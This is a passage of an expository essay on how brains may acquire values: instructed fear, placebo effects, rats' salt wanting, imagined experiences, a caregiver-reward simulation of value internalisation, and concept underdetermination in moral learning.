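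Patients with amygdala damage who heard a similar warning could say that the square might mean a shock, but their bodies did not react to it. A patient known as SP, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides, had the same problem after real shocks. Her skin response to the shock itself was normal, but she never developed one to the blue square that came before it. When researchers showed her the data, she protested that she had known what was coming "from the very beginning". In contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory of events, react to the square but can't report what happened.

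So a person can know that something is dangerous without reacting to it, and words need an evaluator to act on before they can produce a reaction. That evaluator could be something other than the amygdala. Atlas (2023), in *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*, notes that people with amygdala damage do give different ratings to dangerous and safe cues when researchers ask how strongly they expect a shock.

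People in these experiments already disliked shocks, so the instruction only had to connect a colour to something they wanted to avoid. In *Benefits of Implicit Regulation of Instructed Fear*, participants tested the strongest shock they could stand before the experiment began, and then received none during it. Phelps and Banaji give the more abstract example of people with a phobia of germs, who try hard to avoid organisms they have heard about but never seen. But germs cause illness, which innate circuits detect. Instructed fear is therefore good evidence that words can extend an existing value to a new object, but it doesn't show that words can create a value from nothing.

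### Shocks, demonstrations and warnings

In 2004, Olsson and Phelps compared three ways of learning to fear a face. Some people received mild shocks when they saw the face, others watched a video of someone else receiving the shocks, and a third group was only told that they would get shocks with that face. When people saw the face clearly, all three methods produced similar skin responses. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, people still responded if they had learned from shocks or from the video, but not if they had learned from words.

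If the warning had attached fear to the face, a glimpse should have been enough to trigger it, as it was after the other two methods. Instructed fear seems to require recognising the face and remembering what the experimenter said about it, which suggests that the words changed the world model. This evidence depends on people not having noticed the faces, which is hard to establish. Atlas reports that recent meta-analyses found no evidence for the related claim that people can acquire conditioned fear without awareness.

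Learning by watching seems to work more like learning from a shock, perhaps because the observer has an unpleasant reaction too. In *Learning fears by observing others* (2007), Olsson and colleagues found that the amygdala was active both when people watched someone else get shocked and when they later expected shocks themselves. They concluded that learning fear by observation and ordinary conditioning use similar neural mechanisms. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, researchers asked some participants to increase their empathy for the person receiving shocks and others to reduce it. Those who increased it later showed the strongest learned fear. We would expect this if the observer's own distress is the label. It also means that learning by watching depends on whatever makes people respond to each other's feelings.

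### Which responses change on words alone?

People often learn from both instruction and experience, and the two can disagree. Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) studied such cases in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*. They showed 68 people two angry faces, one of which came with a mild shock about a third of the time, and swapped the faces' roles three times. They told 30 people the initial arrangement and announced each swap, while the other 38 had to learn everything from the shocks. After each announcement, both faces appeared at least twice without a shock, so any change in people's responses during that period had to come from the announcement.

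Skin responses reversed immediately. To measure how completely, Atlas and colleagues used the same kind of learning rule as in the spider example, with each face's value representing the expectation of a shock. They added a number $\rho$ for the effect of an announcement, which swaps the two faces' values completely if $\rho$ is 1 and changes nothing if $\rho$ is 0. Among people who had clearly learned the original arrangement, the best estimate of $\rho$ was 0.94 for those who heard the announcements and 0 for those who didn't.

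Suppose the dangerous face has a value of 0.30 and the safe one 0.05. With $\rho$ at 0.94, an announcement changes these to about 0.07 and 0.29. People who got no announcements had a learning speed ($\eta$ in the spider example) of about 0.04. At that rate, the previously safe face would reach 0.29 only after appearing about 40 times, with a shock a third of the time. In the experiment, it appeared only 12 times before the next swap.

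In the brain scans, activity in the striatum and the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex, the areas most often linked to a common scale of value, reversed in response to the announcements. The right amygdala, however, kept responding more strongly to the face that had previously come with shocks, and its activity followed the history of shocks in both groups. This lingering response was strongest in people whose skin responses changed least after the announcements.

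The result seems to conflict with the blue-square experiment, in which words alone activated the amygdala. Atlas and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may be more sensitive to verbal threats when there are no real shocks to learn from. The two experiments also found effects on different sides of the brain, and the lingering response in the right amygdala was not significant when the researchers averaged activity over the whole region. It is plausible that some regions respond to words and others respond only after experience, but this one experiment doesn't establish it.

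Later studies have given it mixed support. Atlas cites an analysis of finer activity patterns that reached similar conclusions about the amygdala. But *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* questions whether scans reliably show the human amygdala responding to learned threats at all. It also notes that large studies have found amygdala activity when people anticipate something unpleasant.

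*The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction* (Meijer, Carpino and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the amygdala helps people learn from shocks. The researchers used focused ultrasound to disrupt the amygdala in 25 healthy people who were learning which pictures of snakes came with a shock. These people learned more slowly, and their fear faded faster once the shocks stopped. Disrupting the hippocampus in 25 other people had neither effect. The amygdala therefore seems to help people learn fears quickly and to make those fears last longer. The experiment didn't test what happens when people are told that the danger has moved, so it doesn't show whether words can bypass the amygdala.

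*Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain* (Atlas, Dildine and colleagues, 2022) repeated the reversal design with painful heat. Forty people heard sounds that signalled high or low heat. The same medium heat hurt more after the "high" sound, whether people had learned the sounds' meanings from words or from experience. Among people who were told when the meanings swapped, expectations depended only on the instructions. But responses in one part of the brainstem that regulates pain followed the original pairings throughout the experiment.

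A placebo experiment that Atlas reviews found a similar division in the rest of the body. For several days, people received drugs that reduced pain or changed their levels of cortisol and growth hormone, and patients with Parkinson's disease received brain stimulation that affected their movement. The researchers then announced a new treatment with the opposite effect, but gave everyone a placebo. Pain and movement changed in the direction of the announcement, while the hormones continued to respond as they had to the real drugs. This result would make sense if the brain has a separate visceral predictor for each bodily reaction, as Byrnes proposes. Some predictors would receive input from the concepts that words activate, and others would respond mainly to cues such as the injection.

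### False instructions and other people's ratings

Words can also change what people learn from later experience. In 2009, Bradley Doll and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between symbols that won with different probabilities, and falsely told them that one symbol was the best, or the worst. The instruction kept influencing people's choices over many trials, although the results contradicted it.

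Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. The striatum might learn the true value of each symbol, while the prefrontal cortex, which holds the instruction, overrides that value during choice. Or the instruction might distort the learning itself, by increasing the effect of results that agree with it and reducing the effect of those that don't. A model with this confirmation bias in learning fitted people's choices best.

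Suppose a symbol wins 40 percent of the time, and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Its true average value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Someone who has heard that it is the best symbol might count each win as 1.5 and each loss as only −0.5. The average is then 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, so a symbol that usually loses acquires a positive value. More experience won't correct this as long as the bias lasts, because each label still depends on a real win or loss, but what the person was told changes the label's value.

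Brain damage can also make expectations from instructions harder to correct. Atlas describes an experiment in which people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex easily learned, from words and experience, which cues meant high or low heat. When medium heat began to follow both kinds of cue, the cues continued to affect these people's expectations and pain more than they affected healthy people's. Atlas suspects that the people with brain damage failed to learn from the unexpected heat. This region may therefore matter more for revising an expectation than for forming it.

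Other people's opinions can affect responses to things that are already rewarding. In 2011, Jamil Zaki, Jessica Schirmer and Jason Mitchell had people rate the attractiveness of faces and then showed them how their peers had supposedly rated them. When people rated the faces again in a scanner, their ratings had moved towards those of their peers. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, had shifted too. The shift in brain activity makes it less likely that people only pretended to agree, but it could have come from a new label or from a new belief about the face. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling participants that the peer ratings were invented and scanning them again. Any change that came only from the belief should then disappear.

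### When the belief changes and the reaction stays

A second placebo study that Atlas reviews comes close to this test. Researchers gave people a sham treatment while secretly reducing their pain, so that they learned to expect relief, and later told them the treatment was inert. The news weakened the placebo effect in people who had trained for one day but not in those who had trained for a week, even though both groups said they expected the same amount of relief. With enough experience, the placebo effect no longer depended on what people said they believed.

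Prejudice may work in a similar way. In an experiment described by Phelps and Banaji, White Americans looked at photographs of unfamiliar Black and White men. People whose amygdala responded more to the Black faces also showed more bias on a test of how quickly they paired Black and White faces with good and bad words (a correlation of 0.58), and blinked more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at Black faces (0.56). Their answers to a questionnaire about racial attitudes did not predict the amygdala response. When the researchers used photographs of famous men with fairly positive public images, such as Martin Luther King and Harrison Ford, the correlations disappeared.

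Phelps and Banaji argue that people usually learn such biases from their culture, without anything bad happening to them, and that the brain may handle these biases much like conditioned fears. If Phelps and Banaji are right, people can absorb values from others that conflict with their own stated beliefs. But the average difference in amygdala response between Black and White faces was not significant, and a correlation can't show how anyone acquired the bias. People may also hide their opinions on questionnaires. The placebo study is stronger evidence that reactions can outlast beliefs, although its participants learned from real relief as well as from words.

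### What happens when the caregiver leaves

Much of what children hear from adults is praise or criticism. If praise is itself rewarding (a later section considers why it might be), it can act as a label for things that no innate circuit detects, such as fairness. But a child who shares her toys only because adults praise her should gradually stop sharing when no adult is there to praise her, for the same reason that the value of Joe's cookie fades.

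Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that a child learns to predict praise and then rewards herself with the prediction. They tested this in a simulation where an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. A caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, while turning on the spot has no penalty. If the square is four steps away, the trip yields 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 once the caregiver has left, so the agent then does better to stay put. An ordinary agent learned to reach the square in 6,000 episodes with the caregiver, but quickly stopped going there after the caregiver left.

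Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second network, which works as follows:

1. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores each situation, its action and the caregiver's reward.
2. The second network trains on these records until it can predict the reward for any action in any situation. It is a reward model in the sense used for chatbots.
3. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions replace the caregiver's rewards, and the agent goes on learning from them.

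The agent's total reward at any moment is

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the network's prediction. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. With this addition, the agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

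The internal reward also helped agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Agents that practised there using only their internal reward did better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. The reward model has the easier task because it only has to detect that the agent has arrived, while the agent has to plan a route. The experiment shows that an agent can find new ways to reach a goal it has internalised. Because the goal was the same green square in every grid, the experiment doesn't show that an agent can recognise the same value in something that looks completely different, as a child must do to extend fairness from sharing toys to trials.

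When the reward model had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent earned more internal reward as it practised but reached the green square less often. It had learned to go round in loops that the model wrongly scored as good. The caregiver was gone, so nothing could correct these scores. More feedback makes this failure less likely, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's prediction error about tenfold.

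In the simulation closest to moral learning, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second agent's path, and only the first agent could move it. After the caregiver left, the agent with a reward model kept helping in new grids, while the ordinary agent stopped. If the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder instead, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders.

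The agent keeps helping after the caregiver leaves because its reward model trains only on rewards from the period when the caregiver is present. If the model had continued training after the caregiver left and treated the absence of praise as a label of zero, it would have unlearned its values too. The programmers prevented this by telling the agent, through $P$, whether the caregiver was there. A child's brain would need its own way to distinguish sharing that nobody saw from sharing that people saw and didn't care about. Byrnes's proposed gate, which stops some predictors from learning when no other person is present, would do this. The simulation shows that such an arrangement can work, but it gives no evidence that children's brains use it.

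### Does the brain have special machinery for learning values?

The agent in these simulations needed only a general-purpose network and a liking for the caregiver's rewards. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people may start with more. In *Innateness in Mind*, he sets out the case for many innate learning mechanisms, including emotional ones that let people acquire their culture's values quickly. He thinks human nature is best understood as "culture-enabling nature".

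Carruthers uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned", and he stresses that innate traits can change. People are born disliking bitter tastes, for example, but many come to enjoy them. An innate mechanism for acquiring values would likewise leave the values open, so the variety of human values doesn't count against it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that biological evolution could hardly have built in the particular rituals or virtues that people in a given culture would prize. They add that a learner who can't plan far ahead benefits from adopting goals that earlier generations found useful. Both points suggest why evolution might favour a readiness to absorb values, but a taste for approval combined with general learning might be enough to explain how people acquire them.

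Carruthers looks for three kinds of evidence that something is innate: natural selection would probably have favoured it, it appears in people everywhere, and it emerges in infancy before much chance to learn it. Experiments with monkeys offer similar evidence about fear. Laboratory-raised monkeys that had never encountered a snake learned to fear a toy one by watching other monkeys. Phelps and Banaji explain that fears of snakes are also stronger and slower to fade than fears of flowers or mushrooms. So some animals seem to be born ready to learn certain fears from each other. But snakes threatened primates for millions of years, whereas a mechanism for learning cultural values would have to work for things too recent to have influenced evolution, such as courts.

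Heyes, whom Carruthers counts among the opponents of his general approach, would expect ordinary associative learning to be enough. To help decide between them, researchers could count how many times an infant has to see a parent's disgusted or delighted face before she avoids or seeks out a new object, and compare this with how many times she has to see a light or hear a sound that predicts good and bad outcomes just as reliably. If the infant's previous experience of faces could explain any advantage they had, no special machinery would be needed. If one or two looks from a parent were enough, a network that trains for thousands of episodes would be a poor model of how children learn values.

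## Can imagining an outcome give it value?

The news report doesn't describe the prison, but the reader can picture a narrow cell, a door that opens only from outside, and photographs on the wall of a daughter growing up. The actual cell may look quite different, but picturing this one still distresses the reader. This suggests that a brain could assign value to things it has never experienced by imagining them as scenes.

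This would take three steps:

1. The world model builds the outcome from pieces of memory.
2. Learned evaluators score it much as they would if it were happening, because they take their inputs from the world model.
3. The brain either uses the score to make a choice and then drops it, or stores it by changing the value of something in the scene.

If the brain uses the score without storing it, imagining only queries evaluators that already exist. Storing the score would make it something like a label, and the reader could finish the article with a value she didn't have before.

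### Rats that suddenly want salt

Rats normally find very salty water disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was paired with sugar water, and a third lever with no squirt. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

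None of these rats had ever lacked salt. Robinson and Berridge injected them with two drugs that mimic a sodium deficiency, then presented the levers the next day without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They treated the other levers as before. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

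A stored value can't explain this, because every experience with the salt lever had been bad. A value function that learned only from those experiences would have kept the rats away until they tasted the salt again and liked it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had learned what the lever predicted, saltiness, separately from how bad it tasted. The next day the lever still evoked saltiness, and the rats' brains judged that saltiness by what their bodies now needed.

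Robinson and Berridge describe the shift with a formula:

$$V = r + \log\kappa + \gamma V_{\text{next}}$$

Here $r$ is the value the animal has learned for the cue, $\kappa$ represents its current bodily state, and $\gamma V_{\text{next}}$ is the discounted value of whatever follows. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, $\kappa$ is 1, so $\log\kappa$ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. In an invented example, the lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing of value follows it. If salt hunger raises $\kappa$ to 150, the value becomes about −2 + 5 = 3. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the formula describes the change without explaining how a brain computes it.

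Innate circuits probably assign much of the value. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when a rat with enough sodium tastes salt, its dopamine neurons fire less than they do at rest. In a rat that lacks sodium, the same taste produces a larger burst of firing than sugar does. The lever therefore only had to evoke the taste for these circuits to value it.

"Imagination" may be too strong a word for this, since rats whose neocortex has been removed still change their response to salt cues when they need salt. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a cue may activate part of the brain's response to the taste, though they add that this falls well short of hallucination. For example, if the arrival of another rat reliably means food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms its companion but doesn't try to eat it. The salt experiment shows that a brain can want something it has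 only ever disliked, but it shows this only for a taste that innate circuits detect, and no innate circuit detects an abstract outcome such as an acquittal.

### When a rat has to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict this one. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead, the rats favoured the action that produced sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

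Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this *incentive learning*. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues, 2018) studied it in mice that had learned to work for sugar water after two hours without food. The researchers then kept food from them for 16 hours. Mice that tasted the sugar in this hungrier state worked harder for it the next day, in a test without reward, but mice that spent the same time in the training box without sugar did not. When the researchers suppressed the orbitofrontal cortex during the tasting, the mice still licked as though the sugar had become more attractive, but they didn't work harder for it later, apparently because they hadn't stored the change in its value.

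Dickinson and Balleine explain this in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) by proposing that cues and actions depend on different processes. A cue that predicts salt becomes more or less attractive as soon as the body's needs change. An action depends on the value the animal has assigned to what it produces, and the animal has to update that value by consuming the result while in the new bodily state. In the salt experiment the lever was a cue, because pressing it had never produced anything.

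*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports both processes in a single task. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. The day after an injection made them ill, the rats performed the second action less but the first just as much. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after being ill also performed the first action less. The researchers infer that the last action before a reward behaves more like a response to a cue. This would also explain some awkward results from Robert Rescorla, whose rats changed their behaviour after an illness without tasting the food again. In his apparatus, nothing stood between the lever and the food tray, so pressing the lever was the last step.

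Dayan and Berridge also discuss a rival explanation. The rat may be able to work out the sugar's new value but be unsure of it because its bodily state is new. Its habit relies on a stored value that is out of date but less uncertain. Suppose the worked-out value is 8, give or take 4, and the habit's value is 2, give or take 1. If the more certain estimate controls behaviour, the rat follows its habit. Tasting the sugar might reduce the uncertainty about the 8 to half a point, and the rat would then act on the worked-out value. Responses to cues may avoid this problem because the rat doesn't also have to estimate whether its action will work.

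Both sets of results can be true under either explanation. If people work the same way, a photograph of the defendant could make the donation button attractive while it is on the screen, but have little effect on what the reader plans to do with her money next month.

### Values worked out from linked memories

The salt lever had appeared just before the salt, but in *sensory preconditioning* a cue gains influence without ever occurring near a reward. A rat might hear a click followed by a tone, and nothing else happens. Later the tone comes with food. If the rat then goes to the food tray when it hears the click alone, it has combined its memories of the two pairings.

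*Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) found that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to respond to a cue whose value they have to infer, like the click, but not to one whose value they have stored from experience, like the tone. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports the same difference in people. Stimulation aimed at a network that includes this area impaired responses that relied on inferred outcomes but not those that relied on experienced outcomes.

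The rat could work out the click's value when it hears the click, by thinking ahead to the tone and the food. Or the click could already have a stored value, acquired when the tone reminded the rat of the click while it was eating. The evidence from rats mostly favours thinking ahead. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), rats would work to hear a cue that had been paired directly with food, but not to hear one like the click. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues found in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) that rats respond less to such a cue once the food has lost its appeal, as we would expect if the response depends on a current forecast of the food. The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to store the link between the cues, not just a value. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*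 (2018), Sadacca, Wied and colleagues recorded cells there that registered which neutral cues went together before either had led to any reward.

People appear to use both methods. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* reports that when people predicted a reward from a cue that had never come with one, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex represented both the linked cue and the reward, and became more closely coupled with activity in the hippocampus. In 2012, Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy found that value could also spread while the reward was arriving. They showed people pairs of pictures, then paired the second picture of some pairs with money. People later tended to prefer the first picture of those pairs, especially when brain activity suggested that they had recalled it during the rewards.

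A value can go out of date more easily if the brain stores it than if the brain works it out afresh each time from the latest facts. A stored value may remain after the facts that produced it have changed.

### Foods that nobody has tasted

In 2013, Helen Barron and colleagues tested how people value new things. According to *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, participants chose between foods such as tea jelly and pea mousse, whose ingredients they knew but had never eaten together. Adding up the values of the ingredients would be a poor way to judge such foods, since someone can like garlic and ice cream separately but not together. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* notes that part of the medial frontal cortex represented the imagined combinations, so people seem to have combined the ingredients in their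 minds before judging the food.

Other apes may do this too. *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* describes a test with new mixtures in which the animals could not learn by trial and error, and concludes that they anticipated how much they would like each one. The human participants, however, often avoided a mixture that contained their least favourite ingredient, even when it was about as good as the alternative. They may have exaggerated how unpleasant it would be, though the samples were small.

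In all these cases, people or animals had already tasted the ingredients. The reader can likewise use her memories of small rooms to imagine a cell, and her memories of goodbyes to imagine a separation. It is less obvious which memories she would use to imagine the injustice, because an innocent man's cell looks the same as a guilty man's.

### Meetings that never took place

To choose tea jelly, the brain has to score it but doesn't have to keep the score. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, tested whether people keep such scores. Participants imagined meeting people they liked or disliked in places they felt neutral about. Their attitudes to the places changed afterwards, even though they had only imagined the meetings.

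An invented example shows how imagining an outcome could change a value without any new information. Someone's evaluator gives "park" a value of 0 and "my friend" a value of 8. She pictures the park, then pictures her friend arriving, and the score jumps from 0 to 8 as her attention moves to her friend. If the later score acts as the label for the earlier one, as in the defer-to-predictor mode that Byrnes proposes, the error is 8. With a learning speed of 0.25, the park's value rises to 2, and after a second imagined meeting it rises to 3.5. The friend's value stays at 8 throughout, and if that value is mistaken, the mistake carries over to the park's value.

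Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, looked for this error in the brain. Forty-nine participants named acquaintances, and the researchers picked ones each participant felt neutral about. On each of 96 trials, a participant chose one of two acquaintances and then spent eight seconds imagining a scene with that person, such as Sally wishing them a happy birthday or returning their bike broken. The scenes were pleasant 80 percent of the time for some acquaintances and 30 percent of the time for others. Participants rated how pleasant each imagined scene was, and this rating served as the reward.

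Participants came to choose the acquaintances paired with more pleasant scenes, and they also liked those acquaintances more when they rated them again outside the scanner. The learning rule from the spider example explained the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than any alternative, including one that assumed people just repeat their earlier choices. Activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with the prediction error, as it does when people learn from real rewards.

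The result is striking because participants knew that Sally had not broken anyone's bike. But much of the surprise came from the researchers, who wrote the scenes. People daydreaming alone choose their own scenes, and it is unclear how often those scenes surprise them. Participants also didn't come to dislike the acquaintances whose scenes were mostly neutral or unpleasant. Dabas and colleagues think those scenes may have been too mild or too faint, or that thinking about someone repeatedly makes people like them a little more, which would have cancelled out the effect of the bad scenes.

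### Imagined exposure

Imagining something can also weaken a learned reaction to it. In 2018, Marianne Reddan, Tor Wager and Daniela Schiller taught people to fear a sound by pairing it with electric shocks. Some then heard the sound repeatedly without shocks, some only imagined hearing it, and others imagined unrelated sounds. Imagining the feared sound reduced the later threat response about as well as hearing it did. Since imagining unrelated sounds didn't work as well, the passage of time can't explain the result. A more recent brain-imaging experiment, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*, also reports that imagined exposure resembles real exposure, but that its effect may be weaker.

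Thinking about something can affect the evaluators behind fear even without a mental picture, which is helpful for abstract values, since people can't picture something like a right of appeal. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* reports an experiment that included people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery. Imagined exposure reduced their fear as much as it reduced other people's. Their fear also returned to a similar degree when the researchers tried to bring it back later the same day, which suggests that imagined exposure, like real exposure, doesn't fully erase what people have learned.

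### Patience with and without a pictured future

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay and $k$ is the person's impatience. With a $k$ of 0.03 per day, €40 in 50 days is worth 40 ÷ 2.5 = €16 now, so the person would rather have €20 immediately. With a $k$ of 0.01, it is worth about €27, and she would wait.

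In 2010, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel offered people choices of this type. On some trials, the later sum appeared with a reminder of something the participant had planned for around that date, such as a holiday in Paris. People were more patient on those trials, especially if they imagined the events vividly. Some of the holiday's value may have spread to the later sum, or the date may have felt closer. People weren't simply making a better estimate of what the money would buy, because the money had nothing to do with the holiday.

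Studies of people with brain damage show that some valuation can go on without such scenes. In 2012, Donna Kwan and colleagues tested a man known as KC, whose injuries included damage to the hippocampus and who couldn't imagine his own future. He discounted delayed money about as much as healthy people do. Two studies from 2015 had conflicting results on whether reminders of future events make people with similar damage more willing to wait. People with such damage can also choose between familiar snacks, but in 2019 Akram Bakkour and colleagues found that they choose more slowly and less consistently than healthy people. Damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex seems to reduce patience more. In 2010, Manuela Sellitto and colleagues found that people with this damage preferred small immediate rewards much more than others did.

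KC presumably knew that more money is better and that waiting is a drawback, and could apply both facts without picturing anything. If so, vivid imagination can shift the value of a distant outcome but isn't necessary for the outcome to have value. The reader might therefore care about the verdict without picturing the cell, although she might then care less, or find it harder to decide what to give.

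### Why forecasts of feeling go wrong

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have spent decades comparing how people expect to feel with how they later feel. In a 1998 study with several colleagues, young academics predicted that being refused a permanent post would make them much less happy for the next few years. But academics who had been refused one in recent years were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

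Gilbert and Wilson's explanation fits the three-step mechanism well. Someone who imagines being turned down for a job pictures the letter arriving, not an ordinary Tuesday two years later when she has a different job and a child to collect from school. Her evaluators may respond quite accurately to that scene, but it is a poor sample of the years after the refusal. She also tends to overlook how well people come to terms with bad news.

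The mismatch may be worse than that, because evaluators learn mostly from real situations, which are full of detail. An imagined scene is sketchy and may combine things that never occur together, so it can be out of distribution even when the real event wouldn't be. An imagined scene can also include only a few prisoners, which may partly explain why concern doesn't grow with the number of victims.

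The academic who dreaded the refusal eventually gets a chance to learn that it was bearable, but the reader can't learn from experience how bad the defendant's sentence is, because the reader will never serve it.

### New label or another query?

When the reader pictures the cell, she gets no new information from the world, and her existing evaluators respond. To that extent, imagining the cell only queries those evaluators, but querying them can have lasting effects. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. The values that best explained their choices shifted during the session, as though people were still constructing those values as they deliberated.

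The experiments on imagined meetings show that the brain can use its own scores as labels for other things. Imagining a scene can give something in it a new value if an existing evaluator already responds to something else in the scene. Imagination therefore spreads value more than it creates it, and it can't show whether the original score was right.

A label from outside can sometimes attach to a thought. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which rats learned that a cue meant a certain food. The rats then got the cue with illness but no food, and later disliked the food. The illness was real, but the food was only in the rats' minds. Imagined exposure may work similarly, because the person thinks of the sound and her body registers that no shock has followed. If the reader's distress is unpleasant enough to act as a real punishment, it could also attach to whatever she is thinking about,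 including the judge or the idea of an unfair trial.

These results are compatible with Byrnes's proposal that some visceral predictors stop learning during imagination, because the change could be stored in a value function that learns from the predictors' responses.

Dabas and colleagues point out that learning without feedback has a drawback. Anxious or depressed people may keep imagining bad outcomes and learn from each one as though it had happened. The same process could strengthen a moral concern. If the reader pictures the cell every night for a month, the case may come to matter more to her even though she has no new information about it.

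## Which concept does an evaluator learn when its labels fit several?

Long before the reader cared about verdicts, her mother saw her hit and hurt her brother, and scolded her. The scolding labelled something about the moment as bad, but didn't specify what. "Hitting is bad", "hurting people is bad" and "being caught is bad" all fit, and they would fit equally well after ten more scoldings of the same kind. This is called *underdetermination*. It matters later because, of the three, only "hurting people is bad" gives her a reason to mind what a court does to a stranger.

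The learning rule from the spider example blends these concepts instead of selecting one. Suppose "hitting", "hurting" and "seen" are three inputs, all active at each scolding, and the label is −9. The three weights fall together until each reaches −3. Only a case in which one of the inputs is inactive can separate the concepts.

| Labels | Weights (hitting, hurting, seen) | Value of a cruel remark that no adult overhears |
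|---|---|---|
| −9 for hitting her brother in view | (−3, −3, −3) | −3 |
| also 0 for hitting a pillow in view | (0, −9, 0) | −9 |
| instead, also 0 for hitting her brother unseen | (0, 0, −9) | 0 |

The girl learns what her mother presumably wanted from the pillow, but learns to avoid witnesses from the unseen blow. After the pillow, her mother's scoldings would still fit the concept "hurting people while someone can see is bad". Her mother can't rule out that concept with more scoldings, because she can scold only what she finds out about. The missing label has to come from somewhere else, such as the girl's own distress when her brother cries.

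### Why a few examples can favour a narrow concept

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far learners generalise from a single case. The probability of treating a new thing like the old one falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them:

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Distance means how different the two things seem to the learner, and $k$ sets how fast the probability falls. If the probability is a half at distance 1, it is a quarter at distance 2 and an eighth at distance 3. Shepard derived the curve by supposing that things with the same consequence, such as poisonous berries, occupy a region whose size and position the learner doesn't know. The further a second berry is from the first, the fewer of the possible regions that contain the first also contain the second.

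Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended this reasoning in 2001 to several examples and to concepts of any shape. According to their *size principle*, an example drawn from a concept is more probable if the concept is small, because there were fewer cases to draw. For $n$ examples that all fit a concept $h$ covering $|h|$ cases,

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

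Suppose "hitting people" covers 10 of the things a small child might do, and "hurting people" covers 100, including those 10. Her mother scolds her three times, each time for hitting someone. If the scolded acts are random examples of the concept her mother has in mind, their probability is 1 in 1,000 under the narrow concept and 1 in 1,000,000 under the broad one, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1. Even if the child started out thinking the broad concept 9 times as probable, the narrow one is now about 111 times as probable. If her mother had meant "hurting people", it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were of hitting.

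But parents usually react to what a child does rather than picking examples at random from a concept. If a child hits when she is angry and rarely hurts anyone in other ways, three scoldings for hitting reflect her habits, and both concepts predict them equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favor of the broad concept.

A little deliberate teaching can change this. Suppose there are 1,000 things she might do, all equally likely, and she assumes that one scolding in ten is for an example deliberately chosen from the concept. Each example then has a probability of 0.0109 under the narrow concept and 0.0019 under the broad one. After three examples, the narrow concept is about 21 times as probable as the broad one, even though the prior favored the broad one.

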